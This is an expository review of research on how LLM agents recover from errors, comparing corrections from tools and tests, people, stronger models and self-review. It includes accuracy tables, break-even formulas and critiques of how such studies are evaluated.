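# How LLM agents recover from errors: outside signals compared with self-generated feedback

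## What counts as a fault, a corrective signal and a recovery

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), which takes in and produces text, to work toward a goal in steps. The model picks an action, such as running a command or clicking a button, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. People use agents to write code, search for information, edit documents and fill in web forms. Agents make errors in all of these tasks, and researchers study what helps them recover. A correction can come from a person, a more capable model, the output of the agent's tools and environment, or the agent's own model reviewing its work. These four sources are hard to compare from the literature, partly because papers use the same words for different things and partly because many comparisons favour one side.

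### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a final message, whether or not the work is correct.

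Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a sales program that crashes on customers who have never ordered anything. The agent finds a function that calculates a customer's average spending per order, which means dividing by zero for these customers. It adds a line that returns 0 in such cases and runs the project's tests. The crash is gone, but a test of the monthly report that used to pass now fails because the report lists three customers instead of two. The test output is added to the agent's prompt. The agent reads the report code and finds that it skips customers whose average is blank. It changes its own line to return a blank instead of 0 and reruns the tests, which all pass.

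Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, put the loop into a formula. Let g be the goal and τₜ the record of the run up to step t, meaning the opening observation and then the reasoning, action and observation of each step. The model, written as a policy π, draws its next action from a distribution that depends on those two things:

aₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | g, τₜ)

So unless someone takes over from the agent, a correction can only work by changing g or τ. The failing test did this, and a remark from the owner would too. When the agent reconsiders its work, it also adds text to τ, but the model computes that text from the g and τ it already had.

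A fault is anything that puts a run off course, whether it is the model's own mistake, like the line returning 0 in the example, or a tool failure. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents in a sandbox (a sealed-off workspace) that rejected two requests and then worked normally again. In ten of 816 runs, the agent escalated the problem instead of retrying, and all ten delivered an empty patch. Fourteen runs that continued all produced a patch, and eight of those passed the tests.

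A fault also differs from its symptom. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) classifies fault types, visible symptoms and root causes separately. The distinction matters in the sales program, where the symptom appeared in the monthly report but the faulty line was in another function. A run that contains a fault can still succeed. Most papers use "error" for something that goes wrong during a run and "failure" for a task that ends badly, and many runs contain only one of the two.

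### Four sources of correction

An environment signal is information the world returns after an action, such as an error message, a test result, a search result or the state of a web page. It can reveal facts that nobody involved had in mind, such as the report's dependence on this one function. Environment signals vary in detail. If the harness had returned only "one test failed", the agent would have had just a verdict. The output that showed two expected customers and three actual ones is a diagnostic signal, because it also gives some idea of what failed and where. If the project had no test of the report, the fault would have been a silent failure, which is a fault that produces no error the agent can see.

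A person can tell the agent what the owner wants. For example, if no file in the project records whether customers without orders belong in the report, the agent cannot settle the question by testing or rereading. People also have other information the agent cannot look up, such as permissions or plans. A person who reads the same code and comments on it offers only a second opinion.

Feedback from a stronger model, whether criticism, advice or a replacement action, is usually also a second opinion. The stronger model has more knowledge and skill, so it might recognise that using 0 for "no data" will distort a later average. But unless it runs something itself, its only information about the run is the record it receives.

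Self-feedback is criticism or advice that the agent's own model writes about its own work. When the model then revises with no new information from outside, the procedure is self-review, which papers call intrinsic self-correction. What it adds is another pass of computation over the same material. That could help: the report code might already be in the record, and the model might have overlooked it. If the agent never opened that file, rereading the record will not put it there. (A related term, reflection, means a written diagnosis of what went wrong, and a reflection may or may not have outside evidence to draw on.)

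Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, divide feedback only into internal and external, so people, other models and tools all count as external. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate the sources further in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey of research up to May 2024. They concluded that models revise well when they have reliable feedback, but that prompted models struggle to produce reliable feedback on their own answers. The survey mostly predates models trained by reinforcement learning to check their own reasoning, so its conclusion about self-review applies to older models.

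Some feedback falls into more than one of these categories. When an agent writes and runs its own test, a result such as a crash is an environment signal about what the program does, but the expected value is self-feedback about what the program should do, because it came from the model. In the sales example, the agent could have written a test requiring an average of 0 for a customer with no orders. The test would have passed and made the mistake look correct. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that a wrong expected value can misdirect the repair.

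In the other common mixture, the critic is the same model as the agent but has tools. In CRITIC, a method Kamoi and colleagues discuss, a model criticises its own answer after searching the web or running Python code. Kamoi and colleagues class the method under external information, even though the model writes all of the criticism, and they list the same method without tools among the negative results for self-review. It seems right to sort feedback by where the information came from rather than by who wrote it.

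Duan and colleagues use "self-recovery" for any error an agent resolves without additional outside help, and they count 725 such cases among 1,403 errors in web and desktop tasks. Those agents were reading fresh pages and screenshots throughout, so the count is useful evidence about agents left alone with an environment but tells us very little about self-review.

### The steps of a recovery

A full recovery means that the fault is gone and the task ends correctly. For that to happen, the fault has to become visible, the agent has to notice it, find its cause and fix it, and the fix has to last until the agent hands over its work. A run can fail at any of these steps.

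Outward signs of an error often appear late. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs of coding agents working in a command-line terminal. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, half had passed the point of no recovery by about step 12, and half had shown a first outward sign of trouble by about step 16. "No recovery" here means that the annotators saw no correct repair afterwards, which does not prove that none was possible. Still, a signal that arrives at step 16 may be accurate but too late to help the agent.

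Errors take longer to become evident in desktop work. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 619 failed runs of computer-operating agents back to their root causes. The error appeared a median of 17 steps after its cause, and in 361 runs it appeared only at the last step. If an agent misreads a quantity and uses it in an order, the order goes through without an error message.

To measure noticing, Hu and colleagues put agents back into the middle of their own failed runs, up to 25 steps after the root cause, without warning them that anything was wrong. No agent explicitly recognized more than 44.0% of the errors from any restart point, and most results were far lower. Averaged over the six agents, runs that noticed the error went on to pass only slightly more often than runs that did not (15.6% against 12.2%). Many of the agents that noticed left the damaged files as they were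 or repaired only some of the consequences. Noticing is also not always a distinct event. In 172 of Duan and colleagues' 725 self-recoveries, the agent carried on and the problem went away without any visible moment of recognition.

The cause of an error gets harder to find as the run grows, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at once. Bolin reports that Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter version when it nears that limit. The agents in *CUA-Recovery* kept their 20 most recent screenshots. When the takeover point moved from 20 to 25 steps after the root cause, and the screenshot of the original mistake dropped out of view, GPT 5.5 noticed more errors (21.0%, up from 16.2%) but completed fewer tasks in three tries (18.9%, down from 25.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that the damage had become easier to see and its origin harder to reconstruct.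 This is plausible, but fewer cases qualified at the later point, so the two sets of figures do not cover quite the same failures.

Local recovery means fixing the fault at hand, which does not guarantee that the agent will finish the task. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error. They completed 18.0% of the runs in which they recovered from only some errors, about the same as the 20.6% for runs with no recovery. Easier tasks probably raise both recovery and completion rates, so the gap does not measure how much a repair helps. The data do suggest that the count of repaired steps can be high even when many tasks fail.

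An agent can also undo its own fix. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, examined 914 failures in which a coding agent had edited the right functions but still delivered a wrong patch. In 97 of them, the agent had written something close to the reference solution and then overwritten or corrupted it. Five of those intermediate patches were identical to the reference. In the sales example, the agent would return the blank, see every test pass, and then put the 0 back while tidying up.

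### Three ways a comparison can mislead

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of its questions correctly at the first attempt. Revision then fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Accuracy afterwards is

a + (1 − a)f − as

Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy (a = 0.8), and revision fixes 30% of its wrong answers (f = 0.3) but spoils 10% of its right ones (s = 0.1). Out of every hundred answers, revision then fixes six and spoils eight, so accuracy drops to 78%. To break even, the model would have to fix wrong answers at four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. The required ratio rises with the model's initial accuracy.

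If the experimenter instead uses the correct answer to decide when to stop, the model revises only wrong first answers, *s* falls to zero, and the same model reaches 86% with the same revision process. Kamoi and colleagues found this method in well-known early studies that reported successful self-correction. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the gains vanished when the models had to decide when to stop without the correct answer. The method improves results even when the revision is a random guess, because on a four-option question, a random choice among the three options left after a wrong first answer has a one-in-three chance of being correct.

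The line is harder to draw in coding, because a test looks like a correct answer. A test is a fair signal if the agent would have it in real use. The monthly report test belongs to the project, so the agent can fairly stop when it passes. Benchmarks usually grade with their own tests. In the one Kim and colleagues used, a patch counts only if it passes the tests for the reported problem and breaks none that passed before. An agent that revises until the grading tests pass is using information it wouldn't have in real use. Kim and colleagues faced a version of this problem. Restoring the five perfect patches solved all five tasks, but they needed the reference solution to know which patches to restore. A variant that used agreement between parallel runs instead of the reference solution raised GPT-5's success rate by 3.0 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

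Extra attempts can also raise the success rate, and that gain can be mistaken for the effect of good feedback. If one try succeeds 30% of the time and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, without any feedback. Someone still has to pick out the successful try, but a revision loop with a reliable stopping rule does that. Kamoi and colleagues therefore ask for baselines that use similar compute, such as a majority vote over several answers. They also criticize methods that search the web only when correcting, because the first answer could have used search too, and some of the apparent gain comes from the search engine.

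In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) compares retries with and without feedback. Automatic checks recomputed an agent's stated total from the tool results it had received and looked for required calls it had skipped. Dubey rolled the flagged runs back to an earlier step and restarted them in several ways, never including the grading answer in the repair prompt. A fresh attempt with no feedback rescued 16% of the 55 failures, while naming the failed check, without giving any values, rescued 45%. Only the difference of 29 percentage points can count as the effect of the feedback.

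Finally, a study that starts only from failed runs has no correct answers to spoil, so the term *as* drops out of the calculation. Such a study can compare one kind of advice with another, but it cannot show that using the procedure on every task would help. Dubey included all 120 runs and counted any correct run that a method broke against that method. Naming the failed check raised overall success from 52% to 73% and broke no correct runs, because the checks had flagged none of them. Dubey also tested a statistical monitor, which raised false alarms on 11 of 63 correct runs. Each false alarm would have exposed finished, correct work to revision.

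## Asking a model to check its own answer

Self-review leaves every answer open to revision, including correct ones, because the model has only its own judgement to decide which answers need work. A harness can easily request a double-check after any answer. Most controlled evidence on self-review comes from single questions with known solutions, not from long agent runs. This limits what researchers can conclude about agents, but it lets them count how often a second look corrects a wrong answer or spoils a correct one.

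### Review with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues prompted each model in three steps to answer a question, review its answer and write feedback, then answer again given that feedback. They allowed up to two rounds of review, and ran the tests both with and without using the correct answer to decide when to stop. The questions came from three datasets on which earlier papers had reported large gains. GSM8K contains grade-school maths word problems, CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts, which the models here had to answer from memory. (The HotpotQA prompt came from Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes itself lessons after a failed attempt.) Scores are percentages of correct answers.

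| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Correct answer used to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

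Much of the gain in the last column comes from the stopping rule. On CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, two random guesses after each wrong first answer would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. With the model reviewing its own answers, accuracy reached 89.7%.

No score rose without the answer key. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA probably fell so far partly because the prompt asked the model to find problems with its answer, which implied that there were some. In one maths example, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems, it wrote that it had made a mistake and changed its answer to a wrong one.

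Self-checking did not improve accuracy even when the prompt was worded neutrally. When Huang and colleagues told Llama-2 that its answer could be correct or incorrect, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one review. GPT-4-Turbo lost at most 3.5 points with the same wording. With another wording, it lost half a point on GSM8K, or one question in a sample of 200. For GPT-4-Turbo, the evidence that self-checking didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

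Huang and colleagues also compared majority voting with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of one model read each other's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, debate scored 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, while voting scored 85.3% and 88.2% with the same numbers of responses. They ran no matched comparison for a single model reviewing itself, but the separate results strongly favor voting. One review took three calls and slightly lowered GPT-3.5's score, while a vote over three answers raised an earlier version of the model from 76.7% to 82.5%.

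### The break-even point

In the notation introduced earlier, a model gets a share *a* of its first answers right, and a review fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. The gain, (1 − a)f, outweighs the loss, as, only if

f / s > a / (1 − a)

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly (a = 0.80), and its review fixes 20% of the wrong answers (f = 0.20) but spoils 6% of the right ones (s = 0.06). Accuracy after the review is 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.792, slightly lower than before. The review fixes wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones, but the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so it would need a ratio of four to break even. With the same rates, a model that started at 60% would improve to 64.4%.

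The tipping point is f / (f + s), here about 77%. If the rates stay the same from round to round, repeated reviews move a model's accuracy towards this point, whether it starts above or below. In this example, each round closes 26% of the remaining gap. Real rates may change between rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's GSM8K score fell by 3.5 points after one neutral review and regained 2 points after the next, though 2 points is only four questions.

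In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng (2026) turn the inequality into a rule for deciding whether to run another round. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) independently derives the same condition and cites Yang and colleagues (2025) as the closest precedent.

Published totals often don't show the rates at which a model fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones. GPT-4's first review on GSM8K took it from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. As Reitich points out, only nine answers were wrong before the review, so it fixed between zero and nine and spoiled between eight and 17. Even if it spoiled only eight, GPT-4 would have had to fix eight of its nine errors to break even. When the answer key was used to keep right answers from being changed, GPT-4 fixed four errors in up to two rounds.

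A review can be fairly good at fixing errors and still lower a model's accuracy. In Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Llama-3.1-70B reviewed its answers to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. It started with 2,921 right answers and 349 wrong ones. It fixed 122 of the wrong answers (35.0%) but changed 159 of the right answers (5.4%) to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points.

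Liu and Meng measured the rates for seven models on three question sets and found that models with a spoil rate above about 0.5%, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Below that rate, o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. A limit this low makes sense for models that are nearly always right. At 95% accuracy, the fix rate must be 19 times the spoil rate to break even, so a review that fixes 10% of wrong answers can spoil only about 0.5% of right ones without lowering accuracy.

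The wording of the prompt can lower the rate at which a model changes right answers to wrong ones. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed its answers, it spoiled 2% of the right ones and its score fell by 6.2 points. When Liu and Meng used a prompt that told it to verify first, it spoiled none and its score rose by 0.2 points. Such a small gain means that the review also fixed almost no wrong answers.

Zhang had eleven models review identical first answers on BoolQ under five instructions, ranging from a strong push to keep the answer to a strong push to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one by the least. Stronger pushes to change the answer produced more additional errors than corrections. In a separate GSM8K run, Zhang told OLMo-3-7B to keep its answer unless it could name a concrete contradiction. The same 533 answers were right before and after the review, so the extra call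 brought no benefit.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A review fixes a wrong answer only if it flags the answer and then repairs it, and it spoils a right answer only if it flags the answer by mistake and then changes it to a wrong one. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) therefore writes each rate as the product of the rates for these two steps. If a model flags half of its wrong answers and repairs 60% of those, *f* is 0.30. Better flagging doesn't help when the model can't repair the answer. For example, if a model never learned the identity of an obscure compound, it has almost no chance of getting it right on a second try, so accuracy stays about the same however many of these errors it flags.

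In reasoning tasks, models appear to be worse at finding errors than at correcting them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, asked five models to locate the first mistake in step-by-step solutions to simple tasks. In one solution, for example, the fourth step drops the word "hypochlorite" from a list of four words being sorted alphabetically. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. The best model, GPT-4, got 52.87% right overall. Having models write out a check of every step made them more likely to report mistakes in solutions that had none.

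PaLM 2 wrote all of these solutions, so most of the models were checking another model's work. The difficulty therefore cannot come only from how a model treats its own text.

Tyen and colleagues then gave models the location of the mistake and had them redo the solution from there. Accuracy rose on all five tasks, with little damage to solutions that were already right. The location is outside information, and it also tells the model that there is a mistake to fix. But Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that location hints hurt correction in all three models tested, and that a model's skill at detecting errors did not predict its success at correcting them. The evidence that models have trouble finding mistakes seems solid on these tests, but how easily they can fix them depends on the model and the task.

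Newer models still have trouble judging their own answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), models attempted 86 competition maths problems eight times each and then chose among their own solutions. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems but picked a correct one for only 41.9%. Its choices still achieved 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, and Gemini-3.5-flash's achieved 43%.

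Taking several opinions from the same model does not make self-correction reliable. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) sampled nine responses per round and tried different rules for continuing, such as revising only if the model judged most or all of them to be wrong. Over repeated rounds, self-correction still mostly broke more answers than it fixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, report that asking a model to review its answer can make it waver between answers or lean towards what the prompt suggests.

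### Errors that a model fixes only in a user's message

A model that leaves an error alone may lack the knowledge to fix it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defined the blind spot as

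1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of a user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message and 28% of errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that had no special training in long reasoning, on errors ranging from mistakes in trivial sums to real mistakes in multi-step maths solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

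Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. Tsui traces the failure to training data. In the ordinary instruction data Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". Examples generated by reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before answering, contained dozens or hundreds.

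Tsui also found a pattern in the models' internal activity that depended on whose turn contained the error. Shifting that activity towards the "user's message" state made two small models correct more of the errors planted in their own turns. "Wait" barely changed this pattern, which suggests that it works through a different mechanism.

If the ability is present but unused, a message from outside can help an agent even if it contains no new information. An error report might work partly because it interrupts the model or arrives in a different role in the conversation. To show that the report's content helps, an experiment therefore needs to compare the report with a prompt that only asks the model to look again. Dubey's retry without feedback, described earlier, controls for the extra attempt but not for the effect of being told to reconsider. The finding also suggests a simple measure,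 giving the agent's work to a second copy of the same model as if a user had written it.

This will probably help less in practice, for two reasons. First, every trial in Tsui's main test contains an error, so the test cannot show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Second, planted errors are easier to catch than a model's own. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. The models had the knowledge to fix at least that many, but around nine in ten still went uncaught when attributed to a user.

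d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, supply the missing count of right answers. They let a small Qwen2.5 model answer maths problems, then asked again with a cue that began with "Wait" and told it to reconsider step by step. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass fixed 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, which works out at 23% of each group. With rates like these, the tipping point is about 51%, so a model that began at 80% would lose heavily from the same behaviour. On cryptic crosswords, the same model gained less than half a point.

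### Tasks where a second look helps

The best-known case for self-review is Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), in which one model drafts, criticises and revises an answer in a loop, with no further training. It showed promise for style and overall quality, which can improve gradually and which a model may judge more reliably than a chain of reasoning. Huang and colleagues accept that self-review may improve these qualities and make responses safer.

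Huang and colleagues challenged one of Self-Refine's results. The task was to write sentences that used all of 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not clearly say that every word had to appear. The feedback prompt then asked the model to look for missing words. In Huang and colleagues' rerun, this feedback step raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirement into the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before any self-review, and self-review lowered it to 75.1%.

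The same doubt applies to some of the largest recent gains. Zhang tested 82 combinations of open models and question sets, and asking the model to review its answer lowered accuracy in 39 of them. But Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K. That starting score is oddly low, since Llama-2, an older but larger model, scored 62.0% on Huang and colleagues' sample. The second prompt may have led the model to write out steps that it had skipped the first time. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim, but the standard review instruction for that task included advice on how to solve it, such as not relying on world knowledge.

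Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report a cleaner success in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They tested five models on several kinds of task, including SAT problems, which give a logical formula and ask for true-or-false values that satisfy it. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. By reviewing their answers, the models removed about two thirds of their initial errors on average. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 92.7%, as review corrected 14.5% of all its answers and spoiled 0.4%.

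In this case the model gets no new information from outside and needs none, because the question contains everything required to check the answer. Similarly, an agent can check a file's columns without new information if its instructions list the required columns and its record already contains the file's text.

Results were weaker where answers are harder to check. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily a solver could verify answers in each BBEH subtask. Subtasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more from review (a rank correlation of 0.65).

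Some of the gains Stav and colleagues report look more like the result of changing answers than of checking them. On very difficult multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, but it changed 63% of its initially right answers to wrong ones. When so few answers are right to begin with, almost any change has a fair chance of helping. The study did not compare review with majority voting, so some of the improvement may come from making a second attempt. The SAT results are harder to explain that way, because a second attempt alone would have changed more right answers to wrong ones.

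If the benefit of review varies from question to question, a system could review only the doubtful answers. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that their cue produced larger gains when the model had been more uncertain in its word choices. Zhang trained small classifiers on labelled examples to predict when a review would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always reviewing cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while reviewing only when the classifier predicted a benefit raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder on Corr2Cause, the classifier left accuracy at 56.1%, missing all of the gain from review. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. The labels are also outside information, although the system uses them before the question arrives.

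### Training a model to correct itself

The survey by Kamoi and colleagues found that large-scale fine-tuning enables self-correction. SCoRe (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to revise its first attempt, with rewards based on whether its answers are correct. *S²R* (2025) trains a model to check its work as well as correct it, with rewards for intermediate steps and for the final answer.

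S²R also compares checking an answer by solving the problem again with checking it by inspecting the existing solution. With Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, solving again gave the right verdict 80.1% of the time overall, against 65.7% for inspection. On first answers, solving again accepted 87.3% of the right ones and caught 67.0% of the wrong ones, while inspection accepted 77.3% and caught 78.2%. Solving again is safer for a model that is usually right, because it sends fewer correct answers to revision.

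Reasoning models do much of their revising before they give an answer. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning that they sometimes recovered from errors in their own text better than from errors in a user's. Ordinary models did worse partly because they often didn't start correcting themselves without a prompt. DeepSeek-V3 recovered from 56.7% of planted errors unaided and from 90.2% with "Wait" added, close to the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

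These successes depend on outside signals to different degrees. Self-Refine and the "Wait" prompt add no training or reward. SCoRe, S²R and DeepSeek-R1 all learned from rewards that checked answers against known solutions. Tsui's fine-tuning used no reward directly, but its examples came from reasoning models. A model trained in these ways has already learned which corrections work, so it can correct itself in use without new information. It is less clear how far this carries over to tasks without checkable answers.

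A "wait" or a change of approach in a model's written reasoning is also weak evidence that the model has corrected an error. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro searched more than a million written-out solutions for places where a model dropped one approach and took up another, and found such shifts in about 6% of the solutions. On maths problems, their small Qwen2.5 model was right in 14.4% of the solutions with a shift and 32.7% of those without. The gap narrowed to about 8 points when they compared solutions to the same problem. These results don't prove that changing approach does harm, since a model has more reason to change approach when an attempt is already going badly.

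Asking a reasoning model to review its answer again has had mixed results. In Zhang's GSM8K tests, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fixed 130 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which began with 1,220 of 1,319 answers right, fixed 27 and made 31 wrong. Much of its reasoning had hit a length limit, so a higher limit might have changed these counts. Even so, it had only 99 wrong answers to fix, while reviewing put all 1,220 right answers at risk.

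## Repairing programs with feedback from the model, a stronger model or a person

After a failed test, a model doesn't have to judge whether its program is wrong, which it does badly when reviewing its own work. It still has to work out why the program failed and then rewrite it. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) separated these two jobs. One model did the rewriting, while the explanation of the bug came from the same model, a stronger model or a person.

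The experiments tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, a smaller model that anyone can download, on self-contained Python problems from two collections. HumanEval consists of short functions, while APPS is harder and ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems. All three models are long out of date, so the experimental design is now more useful than the specific results.

### From a failed test to a new program

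The procedure has four stages. First, a model reads the problem description and writes a program. The harness then runs the program on the problem's tests. If a test fails, it returns an error message with either the crash report or one input, the program's output and the expected output. Next, a model reads the description, the program and the message, and explains in a few sentences what is wrong. Finally, a model rewrites the program with the description, the original program, the message and the explanation in its prompt.

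A model's explanation of an error can be wrong even when the error message is accurate. In one APPS problem, the program must count votes and print the name of any candidate with more votes than every other. GPT-4's program required more than half of all votes, so it failed on a sample election in which the winner had four votes out of eleven. The error message included the expected name. GPT-4 then wrote that the program should also accept a candidate with exactly half of the votes. With that change, the program would still fail the test, because four is less than half of eleven.

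The tests that trigger a repair are also used to grade the result. Olausson and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer is unlikely to have tests for every snippet. But every method gets the same tests in the comparisons below, so this limitation affects the absolute scores more than the differences between methods.

### A repair or a fresh attempt

Every repair uses up a call that could have produced a new program from scratch. Olausson and colleagues therefore counted all the programs in a run. If a model writes *n* first attempts and then *r* repairs of each, the total is

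k = n + nr

and the fair rival is *k* fresh programs from the same model. Either method succeeds on a problem if at least one of its *k* programs passes the tests.

GPT-4's success rate on APPS was 1.05 times as high with ten first attempts and one repair of each (up to 20 programs per problem) as with 20 fresh programs. With two first attempts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times as high as with 22 fresh programs. In the best setting, repair raised its success rate by 8% over fresh programs alone. Repair barely helped GPT-3.5 on APPS as a whole, but it raised the model's success rate on the competition problems by up to 34%.

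The gains were small partly because a model can usually solve the problems on which it repairs well by starting again. The first attempts also matter more than the number of repairs, probably because a varied batch is more likely to include a program that is nearly right, and repeated repairs rarely fix a program with a hopeless approach.

Counting programs also slightly overstates the benefit of repair, because it leaves out the text the model writes to explain failures. When Olausson and colleagues instead measured the amount of text the models generated, the main trends held. Repair looked somewhat less useful when the model worked on one program at a time, as it would with a person in a chat window. In 2023, then, a model that had an accurate test result and wrote its own explanation of the failure did only slightly better than one that discarded the program and started over.

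### A stronger model explains the bug

Olausson and colleagues suspected that the explanations were limiting repair. To test this, they had a stronger model explain a weaker model's failures, and the weaker model then rewrote the programs. The table gives the percentage of rewritten programs that passed all the tests.

| Model that writes and repairs | Own explanation | GPT-3.5 explains | GPT-4 explains |
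|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama, HumanEval | 9.1 | 20.1 | 39.3 |
| Code Llama, APPS | 1.1 | 2.2 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, APPS | 4.7 | not tested | 11.5 |

In all of these pairings, repair with the stronger model's explanations beat both self-repair and fresh attempts, however many programs the models were allowed to write. Code Llama could evidently fix many bugs that it could not diagnose. This fits Tyen and colleagues' finding that models are good at correcting a solution once they know where the mistake is.

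Changing which model wrote the explanation also slightly changed the procedure. In self-repair, the model wrote its explanation and the new program in a single reply, while the pairings used separate requests. The comparison also matches only the number of programs and leaves out the price of the stronger model. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could have asked it to write the program directly, so the result is better evidence about what limits repair than about how to build a coding system.

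GPT-3.5's 11.5% with GPT-4's explanations can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 10.8% when repairing its own APPS programs, because each model started from its own failures. GPT-4 failed less often, so the programs it had left to repair probably came from harder problems.

### People explain GPT-4's bugs

No stronger model was available to explain GPT-4's failures, so Olausson and colleagues asked people to explain them. They took 40 failed GPT-4 programs, two for each of 20 APPS problems. Sixteen participants explained five programs each, so every program had two human explanations. For each program, GPT-4 then made 25 repairs from each human explanation and 25 from each of two explanations it wrote itself.

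| Problem level | Failed programs | Repairs that passed, GPT-4 explains | Repairs that passed, people explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 28 | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 6 | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 6 | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 40 | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The human explanations led to 1.58 times as many working repairs. The advantage seems to grow with difficulty, but the harder levels contain very few programs. At competition level, 35 of the 44 working repairs that followed human explanations came from a single program.

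People's explanations led to more working repairs than GPT-4's for 20 of the 40 programs and fewer for five, with 15 ties. For nine of the tied programs, none of the 100 repairs worked. Two explanations from the same source could also have very different results. For one introductory problem, all 25 repairs based on GPT-4's first explanation worked and none based on its second did, and the results for the two human explanations of that program were split the same way.

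The explanations differed most clearly in accuracy. On a quick reading, Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously wrong, compared with seven of the 80 from people. That leaves 73 plausible explanations from people and 48 from GPT-4, a ratio of 1.52, close to the ratio of working repairs. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that accuracy accounts for much of the gap in repairs.

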